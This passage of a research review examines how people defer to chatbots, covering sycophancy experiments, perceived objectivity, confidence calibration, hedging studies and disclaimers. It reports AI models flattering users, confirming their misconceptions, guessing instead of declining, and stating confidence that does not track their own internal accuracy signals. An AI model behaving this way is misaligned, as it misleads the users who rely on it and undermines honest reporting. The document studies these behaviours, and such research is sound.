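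The AI label did not strengthen the effect of sycophancy. Participants rated the supposed human about 0.6 points higher than the supposed AI on capability and 1.1 points higher on integrity, but neither the label nor the tone of the replies significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The result for the label resembles the earlier finding that labels barely changed the influence of AI-written policy messages. If looking like an impartial instrument gave flattery special authority, the AI label and the machine-like replies should have increased its effect.

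### Which came first, the persuasion or the objectivity?

In the experiment with labels, participants also rated how objective the adviser seemed, and sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings. For each additional unit of perceived objectivity, the estimated effect on participants' belief that they were right grew by 0.72 points, and the effect on their willingness to make amends grew by 0.52 points.

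This result suggests that perceived neutrality lends weight to flattery, but it doesn't establish this, because Cheng's team measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it. Participants judged the adviser after reading its verdict, so the verdict could have shaped that judgement. The same pattern would appear if people call an adviser objective because it has persuaded them.

Suppose that everyone starts at 4 on the scale of feeling in the right. Half read that they were right and half that they were wrong, and in each group half the readers accept the verdict. Those who accept it move two points and call the adviser objective, while the others stay at 4 and call it biased:

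| | Told they were right | Told they were wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who call the adviser objective | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Readers who call the adviser biased | 4 | 4 | 0 |

People in this example decided whether to believe the adviser before forming an opinion of it, so perceived objectivity had no effect on their susceptibility. A researcher who saw only this table might wrongly conclude that perceived objectivity makes people four points more susceptible.

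To rule this out, an experimenter could change the belief before anyone sees a verdict, for example by telling some participants that the adviser had passed a test in which it heard both sides of 100 disputes, and telling others that it had failed. If flattery then worked better on the first group, perceived neutrality would be the cause. The experiment with labels randomly varied a related belief and found no significant effect on people's judgements. But an AI label also makes people trust the adviser less, which could offset any gain from seeming more objective.

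### Whether people notice the bias

The *Science* paper states that participants frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The October 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that GPT-4o found remarks calling the AI objective, unbiased or neutral in 7% of participants' written reflections on the sycophantic model and 8% of those on the critical one. The difference was not significant.

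This count is weak evidence that the two models seemed equally objective. It misses anyone who didn't mention the subject, and it mixes different kinds of praise. GPT-4o was instructed to count remarks that the AI was "not simply siding with the user", and one of the examples was praise for the AI because it would not just say "I was right the whole time". The count therefore combines accurate remarks of this kind about the critical model with mistaken remarks that the sycophantic model was unbiased, so the two groups' totals can be similar even if people see the models quite differently.

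Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political conversations with chatbots, with 3,285 participants. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had given both kinds a slant.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to affirm their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions, while a control group chatted with it about owning cats and dogs. The second had 1,019 participants and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts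 for or against the person's view and others only express approval or disagreement.

Talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and talking to a disagreeable one made them less so. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while the chatbot's approval mainly explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the results of the number game, in which well-chosen examples misled players more than compliments did. It also suggests that people look for bias in the wrong place, since a user who distrusts gushing praise may still accept a list of accurate facts that all support one side.

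Rathje and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so their result shows that agreement changes how biased a chatbot seems. People were right that a chatbot instructed to challenge them was not neutral, but they noticed bias only when it went against them. Batista and Griffiths attribute a similar finding to Cheng's preprint, but the questionnaire described in the preprint includes no rating of bias, so the only support for the claim is Rathje's political study.

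### The cost of being accurate

People may also trust a chatbot less when it tries to be objective. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change it. Another version was mildly sycophantic, a third was strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions about its manner.

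All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on general knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, the objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the baseline with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%.

Two hundred people then discussed three topics with one of the versions: social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On average, they rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5 and in the baseline at 4.26. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. People ended up less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% for the baseline, though the objective version changed opinions about as often as the other versions did.

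Participants never saw the test scores or the name "objective", so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. They rated trust rather than objectivity, and the objective version may have lost trust because it sounded blunt. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. Participants trusted the strongly sycophantic version no more than the baseline, which suggests a limit to how much trust a chatbot can gain by agreeing.

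Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated agreement from tone. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the person's opinion or kept to a balanced position. Some versions complimented the person and others used a neutral, informative tone. Moving towards the person's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effects when it also gave compliments.

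Cheng's team similarly found that sycophancy raised people's trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and chatty than when it was machine-like, though that estimate is very imprecise. People may therefore see agreement as an honest conclusion when the tone is neutral, but suspect a motive when it comes with compliments. This is some of the better evidence that neutrality helps a sycophantic adviser, but it concerns trust. In Cheng's experiment, tone did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were right.

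### Novices who blamed themselves

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied sycophancy in a task with checkable results. They asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them.

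Students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's performance and that of the best available fix when they used the corrective chatbot, but only 5% when they used the sycophantic one. They held misconceptions and relied on the chatbots about equally often in both conditions, but the answers they relied on differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken theory, received code irrelevant to the real problem, and spent several turns trying to get it to work.

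Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked about differences, 12 of the 24 had noticed none, and five mentioned things like formatting or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything related to sycophancy. Some who noticed that the answers differed blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

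With only 24 students, the study could have missed moderate differences in the ratings. Students recognised that the corrective chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and that they had improved more while using it, but they seem not to have connected this with the sycophantic chatbot's willingness to agree. Another student, who relied heavily on AI for coursework, said that if they were wrong, the chatbot "should correct me". Someone who expects this will take a lack of correction as confirmation, but a sycophantic chatbot won't point out the mistakes they most need to hear about.

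### Sycophantic advice that brought people together

Sycophancy does not always push people further the way they were already leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,510 Americans who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

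Participants first said which way they were leaning on a decision. They then made it without a chatbot, or after chatting with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards higher choices, such as larger gifts to a stranger, ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards lower ones. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, to 0.81. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

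The authors think people learned from the chatbot and allowed for its slant. On tasks with correct answers, people who chatted with the ordinary version made somewhat smaller errors. Opposing groups also moved closer together when the chatbot gave more facts and counterarguments. People who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than those who used it less, perhaps because they knew what to expect. Similarly, a user who knows that the chatbot in the opening example confirms 60% of false claims can still learn something from it.

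The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Convergence is also not always an improvement. If a model favours moderate gifts, it will pull generous and stingy people towards the middle even if both had good reasons for their choices. The chats lasted no more than four minutes, and few of the tasks threatened anyone's opinion of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in politics or personal conflicts.

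Conlon and Schwardmann's results are compatible with those of Cheng's team, because they compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while the *Science* experiments compared a chatbot that approves with one that condemns. A man planning to skip his sister's wedding might get better advice from a frank chatbot than from a sycophantic one, but even the sycophantic one might be better than no advice if it mentions a drawback he hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, its influence shifted towards people's initial leanings, as one would expect from the *Science* experiments.

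The number game is harder to reconcile with these results. In that game, the ordinary chatbot supplied all the new evidence and chose examples that rarely challenged the player. In the 30 decisions, the chatbot also supplied general knowledge and some counterarguments, so even slanted advice contained something new. Asking a chatbot about a quarrel could resemble either case, since it has a lot of general information about couples but usually gets only one side of a particular argument.

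### Two explanations

Users who believe a chatbot is neutral might give its flattery more weight, or the chatbot might look neutral to users because it agrees with them.

The case for the first explanation is mainly theoretical. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the chatbot misleads people only because they assume its examples are a fair sample, and someone who knew how it chose them would not be misled. Sun and Wang also found that people trust an agreeable chatbot more if its tone is neutral. But the correlation in the *Science* paper could reflect causation in the opposite direction, and neither the AI label nor the machine-like tone increased sycophancy's effect on people's judgements.

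Better evidence supports the second explanation, because Rathje and colleagues assigned agreement at random and found that it changed how biased the chatbot seemed. A possible reason is what psychologists call naive realism. People tend to think they see the world as it is, so anyone who agrees with them seems to be responding to the facts, while anyone who disagrees seems uninformed or biased. The objective version's lower trust ratings in Naveed and Fain's study are also consistent with the second explanation, though trust is not the same as perceived neutrality.

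It can be reasonable to judge a source by whether it agrees with you. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she was right in an argument. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, one that is right 90% of the time, or a useless one that is right half the time. A good judge would agree with her 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and a useless one 50% of the time. If the chatbot agrees, the probability that it is a good judge rises from 50% to 74/(74 + 50), or about 60%, and her confidence rises to about 90%. If it disagrees, the probability that it is a good judge falls to about 34%.

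Now suppose she thinks the chatbot is either a good judge or a flatterer that always agrees. Its agreement lowers the probability that it is a good judge to 74/(74 + 100), or about 43%, while a single disagreement would prove that it is not a flatterer. So agreement makes a chatbot look neutral only to people who do not suspect flattery. The participants in the political study seem to have overlooked the possibility of flattery, while the frequent AI users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study may have allowed for it.

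Both explanations could be true. In the first version of this example, one agreement makes the woman more confident in herself and in the chatbot, so she will give its next agreement more weight. The experiments measured only one conversation or a few short ones, so they can't show whether this happens over months of use.

The second explanation also poses a problem for developers. OpenAI wants people to trust ChatGPT to be objective, but if users see agreement as neutrality, a model could earn high ratings for objectivity by telling each side of a dispute that it is right. Testing the model with both sides of the same dispute would reveal this, but users normally present only one side.

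## Experiments on hedging and stated confidence

A chatbot might limit misplaced deference by marking which of its answers are doubtful. Astronomers did something similar when they published a standard error beside a star's timing. A chatbot's nearest equivalents are a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and a stated confidence, such as "85%".

A hedge is informative only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it hedges 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones, a hedged answer is wrong 60% of the time and an unhedged one 10%. If it instead hedges half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, an answer is wrong 20% of the time with or without a hedge, so the reader learns nothing from the hedge. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes has the same problem, because it appears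 under every answer.

### Calibration error and discrimination

When confidence is a number, researchers can measure how far it is from the truth with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

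Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and 60% in another 100, and 60 of each hundred are right. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first group and zero for the second, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The stated confidence does not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because the answers at 90% are no more accurate than those at 60%. If the model stated 60% for all 200 answers, its calibration error would be zero, but readers still wouldn't know which ones to check.

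Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores 0.5. If it stated 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one, it would score 1 despite a calibration error of about 0.37, and a reader who worked out the pattern could spot every mistake.

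### How models behave now

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, to measure how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a question correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The models were not all tested at the same effort setting, but that seems unlikely to account for such a wide range.

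If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, one with a guessing rate of 59% will give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, so 28% of the answers it gives will be wrong. One with a guessing rate of 4% will give one or two wrong answers, so about 3% of its answers will be wrong. A user who defers equally to both models will accept many more wrong answers from the one that guesses more often.

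A guess does less harm if it is suitably hedged, but models are not good at this either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient may therefore learn less about the uncertainty than a calm one who asks the same question.

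Models often have better information about their own accuracy than they give users. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict how often it would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts. The activity contained well-calibrated information about this accuracy rate even when the prompt didn't mention confidence. But the pattern that carried this information was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the model's stated confidence.

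A model's stated confidence may partly reflect that it has settled on an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found this pattern even though its prompt explicitly asked models how likely their answers were to be correct. High stated confidence may therefore give the user little information about whether an answer is right.

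### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues argue that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Three of the four work at OpenAI. The team asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

Some of these errors come from the initial training on text. A model can learn spelling from a huge number of examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has little evidence for a date that appears only once. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model with only this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument relies on producing a valid statement being harder than recognising one. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false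 ones will also produce false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate in telling them apart.

Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests use the right-or-wrong scoring described earlier, which favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. So a model that declines when unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and its developer will look worse on the leaderboards.

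They propose that each test question should state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should decline to answer. At 95%, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

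This argument explains why models guess, but not why their guesses sound confident. Under right-or-wrong scoring, "I'm not sure, but I think it's 1880" earns the same point as "1880", so leaving out the hedge doesn't raise the score. The argument also doesn't explain why one model guesses 4% of the time and another 59%, since every developer has the same incentive to do well on these benchmarks. Developers apparently have a lot of control over how often their models guess.

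Human ratings may explain the missing hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open-source reward model, a scoring formula that developers fit to raters' choices. On 183 questions and replies about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The human ratings behind the model showed a much weaker preference against hedges, which appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Some of the rejected texts may also have been worse in other ways. But a slight dislike of hedges among raters can apparently become a heavy penalty in training, much as a slight preference for agreement can lead to sycophancy.

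Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces the text that best fits that answer, which is usually an assertive explanation. This is consistent with the later finding that reported confidence tracks commitment.

### Plain answers sound confident

The best-known experiments on hedging used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence about readers than about current chatbots. Zhou's team put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their replies. When encouraged to show their reasoning or certainty, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of their confident answers were wrong, compared with about 68% of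 their hedged answers. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but the confident answers were wrong too often to rely on safely.

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries. For each of 106 questions, participants saw only the opening of a reply by an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. If people hear a plain statement as a confident one, a model that rarely hedges will seem sure of nearly everything. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of wording, though, because participants had almost no other information to judge by.

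### The calibration gap

Steyvers's team ran experiments with 301 people to compare models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, or to the word "true" when they asked it to check a short answer. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the readers' confidence track the model's accuracy.

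Readers had a much larger calibration error than the models, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence.

Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers who expected a model's usual accuracy would therefore have been too optimistic. But this doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends on how readers ranked the answers, not on their overall optimism.

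Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some readers saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Across the three models, readers' AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users who take length as a sign of care will therefore trust a long wrong answer more than a short wrong one.

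The researchers also varied how sure the explanations sounded, and readers' confidence rose and fell accordingly. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's real confidence, they kept only the cases where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Both the calibration gap and the difference in AUC narrowed substantially. This was a simulation from existing data, so no reader used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

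However, better-placed hedges did not help people answer the questions. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it, so a hedge is more useful to someone who can look things up.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

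Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, let people look things up. They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and allowed them to use any resource they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows how often each group gave the right answer:

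| | All questions | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with no hedges. They cut overreliance from 67% to about 52% without increasing underreliance, though this analysis was unplanned. The improvement with impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. People with no AI still did best, probably because they searched the internet on 93% of questions, compared with 19% for those who saw AI answers without hedges.

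The researchers in this experiment added hedges to right and wrong answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges could still help because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution worthwhile. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that is a net gain of about 2 percentage points. If the same changes applied to an AI that was right 80% of the time, the hedges would lower accuracy by about 6 points. Adding hedges at random to a fairly accurate chatbot might therefore make its users less accurate.

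*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests the placement of hedges more directly. In the study, 210 people judged whether an AI had correctly followed instructions to place puzzle pieces. In one version, the researchers used the true answers to put hedges on the AI's mistakes. In another, they hedged about equally often but placed the hedges using a measure of the AI's own uncertainty, which was only weakly related to its mistakes.

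Both kinds of hedging lowered the AI's apparent confidence, which readers rated at 57 to 59 out of 100 with hedges and 83 to 86 without. But only the accurately placed hedges clearly helped people tell correct moves from incorrect ones. Only 42 people saw the hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, it suggests that a chatbot can sound suitably humble without its users getting better at spotting its errors.

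### Numbers and words

Stated percentages are more precise than phrases such as "fairly sure", but people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some understood the number as the probability that the reply was correct. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the source the AI cited. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

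These readings can have different consequences. If a reply about a medicine makes 20 claims and is labeled "85%", one reader may think there is a 15% chance that something is wrong, while another may conclude that three of the claims are wrong and look for them. One interviewee thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Such a user would rely on the number instead of checking the answer, even if the developer had meant the number only as an estimate.

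Verbal hedges have a fairly stable meaning on average. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train models to hedge, and bases its choice of phrases on a review by Vogel and colleagues (2022). That review found average numerical meanings for 35 common expressions, which run fairly evenly from "impossible" to "definite". But Warren and colleagues point out that individuals differ a lot in what they take a phrase like "very confident" to mean, so a model can choose the right phrase for the average reader and still mislead many people.

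Warren's team also ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one example chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, icons with a confident or cautious sentence, or nothing extra. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again.

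Warren and colleagues found that the confidence and source indicators had small effects on people's first impressions, and that these effects disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. In the interviews, one person had said they would be "very mad" at an AI that was confident and wrong, and would probably stop using it. The experiment found no such lasting effect, but participants were rating an example that had no consequences for them. Someone who had followed confident but wrong medical advice might well react as the interviewee predicted. Each person also saw only one answer, so the experiment could not show whether anyone learned to use the indicators.

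### Learning what a chatbot's confidence means

People who use the same model repeatedly might learn to correct for its overconfidence, as astronomers corrected for an observer's slow reactions. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust* (2026). In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by working out how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right.

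Li and Steyvers describe each person's interpretation with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, b is the person's basic trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Someone who took the stated confidence at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. Before people had any experience with this AI, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A person with these values treats a stated confidence of 10% as about 29%, 50% as about 65% and 90% as about 89%. So people initially trusted the AI more than its stated confidence justified when that confidence was low.

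After each round, the formula adjusts b and w according to how surprising the result was. If the AI is confident and wrong, for instance, both numbers fall. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether the AI was right:

| The AI's stated confidence | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

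People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low about as well as they learned the standard version. They had much more trouble when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% never learned this pattern well. So a poorly calibrated AI can still be useful if its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and its users get regular feedback.

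Zhou's team had found a less encouraging result with verbal hedges. Each group had 25 participants, who played 50 rounds with Marvin and learned after each round whether it was right. When Marvin's hedges always matched its accuracy, participants made good decisions 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and well calibrated afterwards. This group made good decisions in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. For a third group, Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers in the early rounds. This group recovered fully, making good decisions in 98% of the later rounds.

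The two studies' results may differ because Li and Steyvers kept the AI's pattern constant, while Marvin's pattern changed partway through. A person can learn to subtract a fixed amount from a boastful colleague's estimates, but will find it harder if the colleague suddenly becomes modest. Companies update commercial chatbots often, so a user's correction for one version may not suit the next. However, Zhou's groups were small, and the later study didn't test a change of pattern.

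Badly calibrated AI confidence can make people's own judgements better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged the probability that an image showed a blast cell, an immature blood cell. During training, some saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI, some saw a recalibrated version, and others saw only the AI's yes-or-no predictions. They then made judgements without feedback. The miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration, possibly because people tend to be too sure of themselves and cautious advice brings them closer to the right level of confidence.

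All this learning requires feedback, which people who ask a chatbot about personal disputes rarely get.

### Doubtful or scrupulous?

A hedge could make a chatbot seem either less objective or more objective. The chatbot might seem less like a neutral machine because, unlike a thermometer, it would be expressing doubt, and users' deference might then fall by more than the doubt itself would justify. Or the hedge might make the chatbot seem scrupulous, much as the ragged edges in Christeller's tissue pictures might lead a reader to trust him more. Users might then trust its unhedged answers more.

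In Kim and colleagues' comparison of hedges, first-person hedges may have reduced trust by making the system seem less capable, rather than by breaking its appearance of neutrality. They lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while the rating with impersonal hedges was 3.36. Although "I'm not sure" sounds more like a person than "It's not clear" does, people rated the system about equally human-like in all three groups (3.00 with first-person hedges, 3.07 with none and 3.13 with impersonal ones). When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, about 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed its own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

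There is also some evidence against the assumption that a machine-like image increases deference. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. However, that video explained how models generate text and did not present them as impartial instruments, so it may have reduced reliance by teaching people about the technology.

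*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on different ways of showing a model's uncertainty, provides the best support for the idea that hedges make a model look scrupulous. When the researchers marked uncertainty on individual words, people agreed with the AI more overall but did not get better at detecting its errors. When they marked it on the relations between things in the answer, people did not agree with the AI more often, but they clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. Users seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking, as they might with a careful instrument.

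Kim's results offer little support for this second idea. If hedges made the system seem scrupulous, people should have trusted its unhedged answers more. Participants agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers when some other answers had impersonal hedges, 80% when some had first-person hedges, and 81% when none were hedged. The researchers didn't test these differences. Hedges also didn't make people feel they understood the system's answers better. Only a few participants thought the system was managing its image, including one who said it hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

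None of these experiments measured whether hedges change how impartial a model seems, so they can't show that perceived objectivity explains any of the effects. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments on confident wording, accuracy and length of explanation, but their outcome measures are trust, attention and emotional engagement. A direct test would give two groups the same chatbot answers, with hedges added to some of them for one group only. It would then ask both groups how impartial the chatbot seemed and compare how often they accepted the answers that were identical for both.

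The experiments also used questions with right answers, but the doubt in a personal dispute is often different. If a woman describes an argument with her husband, the most useful hedge may be "I have only heard your side", which tells her that evidence is missing and is hard to express as a percentage. Users may not mind much if such warnings are absent. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren's team, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its health advice, but only 58% thought so about relationship and family advice.

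## Trials of ways to reduce misplaced deference

A good remedy for misplaced deference makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. Take the 100 questions from the first section, of which a model answers 80 correctly, and the trusting user who accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Suppose now that when this user rejects an answer, they get the question right half the time. They reject eight answers, get four of those questions right, and score 76 + 4 = 80. The table compares this with two imaginary remedies:

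| | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Overreliance | Underreliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| Blunt warning | 60 | 12 | 60% | 25% | 74 |
| Selective remedy | 74 | 8 | 40% | 7.5% | 83 |

The blunt warning lowers overreliance and still costs the user six points, because they reject 16 more right answers and only four more wrong ones. If q is the chance that a user gets a question right after rejecting the model's answer, then

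change in score = q × (extra wrong answers rejected) − (1 − q) × (extra right answers rejected)

Someone who can look things up has a high q and loses little by being suspicious. Any remedy can help less when the model is more accurate. The selective remedy makes the user reject an extra 40% of wrong answers and an extra 2.5% of right ones. With q at one half, it would lower the score if the model were right more than about 94% of the time. Many trials plant errors in half of the answers. This favours any kind of caution, as it did in the experiment with first-person hedges.

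### General warnings

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easy to display but may not have much effect. In October 2023, researchers in Germany asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read the same chat with a program called ChatAI, and half also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

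The disclaimer made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of its objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Over half of the participants failed a question about whether they had been told of the data sources, but excluding those participants did not change the results. ChatAI's information was accurate, so a more effective disclaimer would have made people doubt true information.

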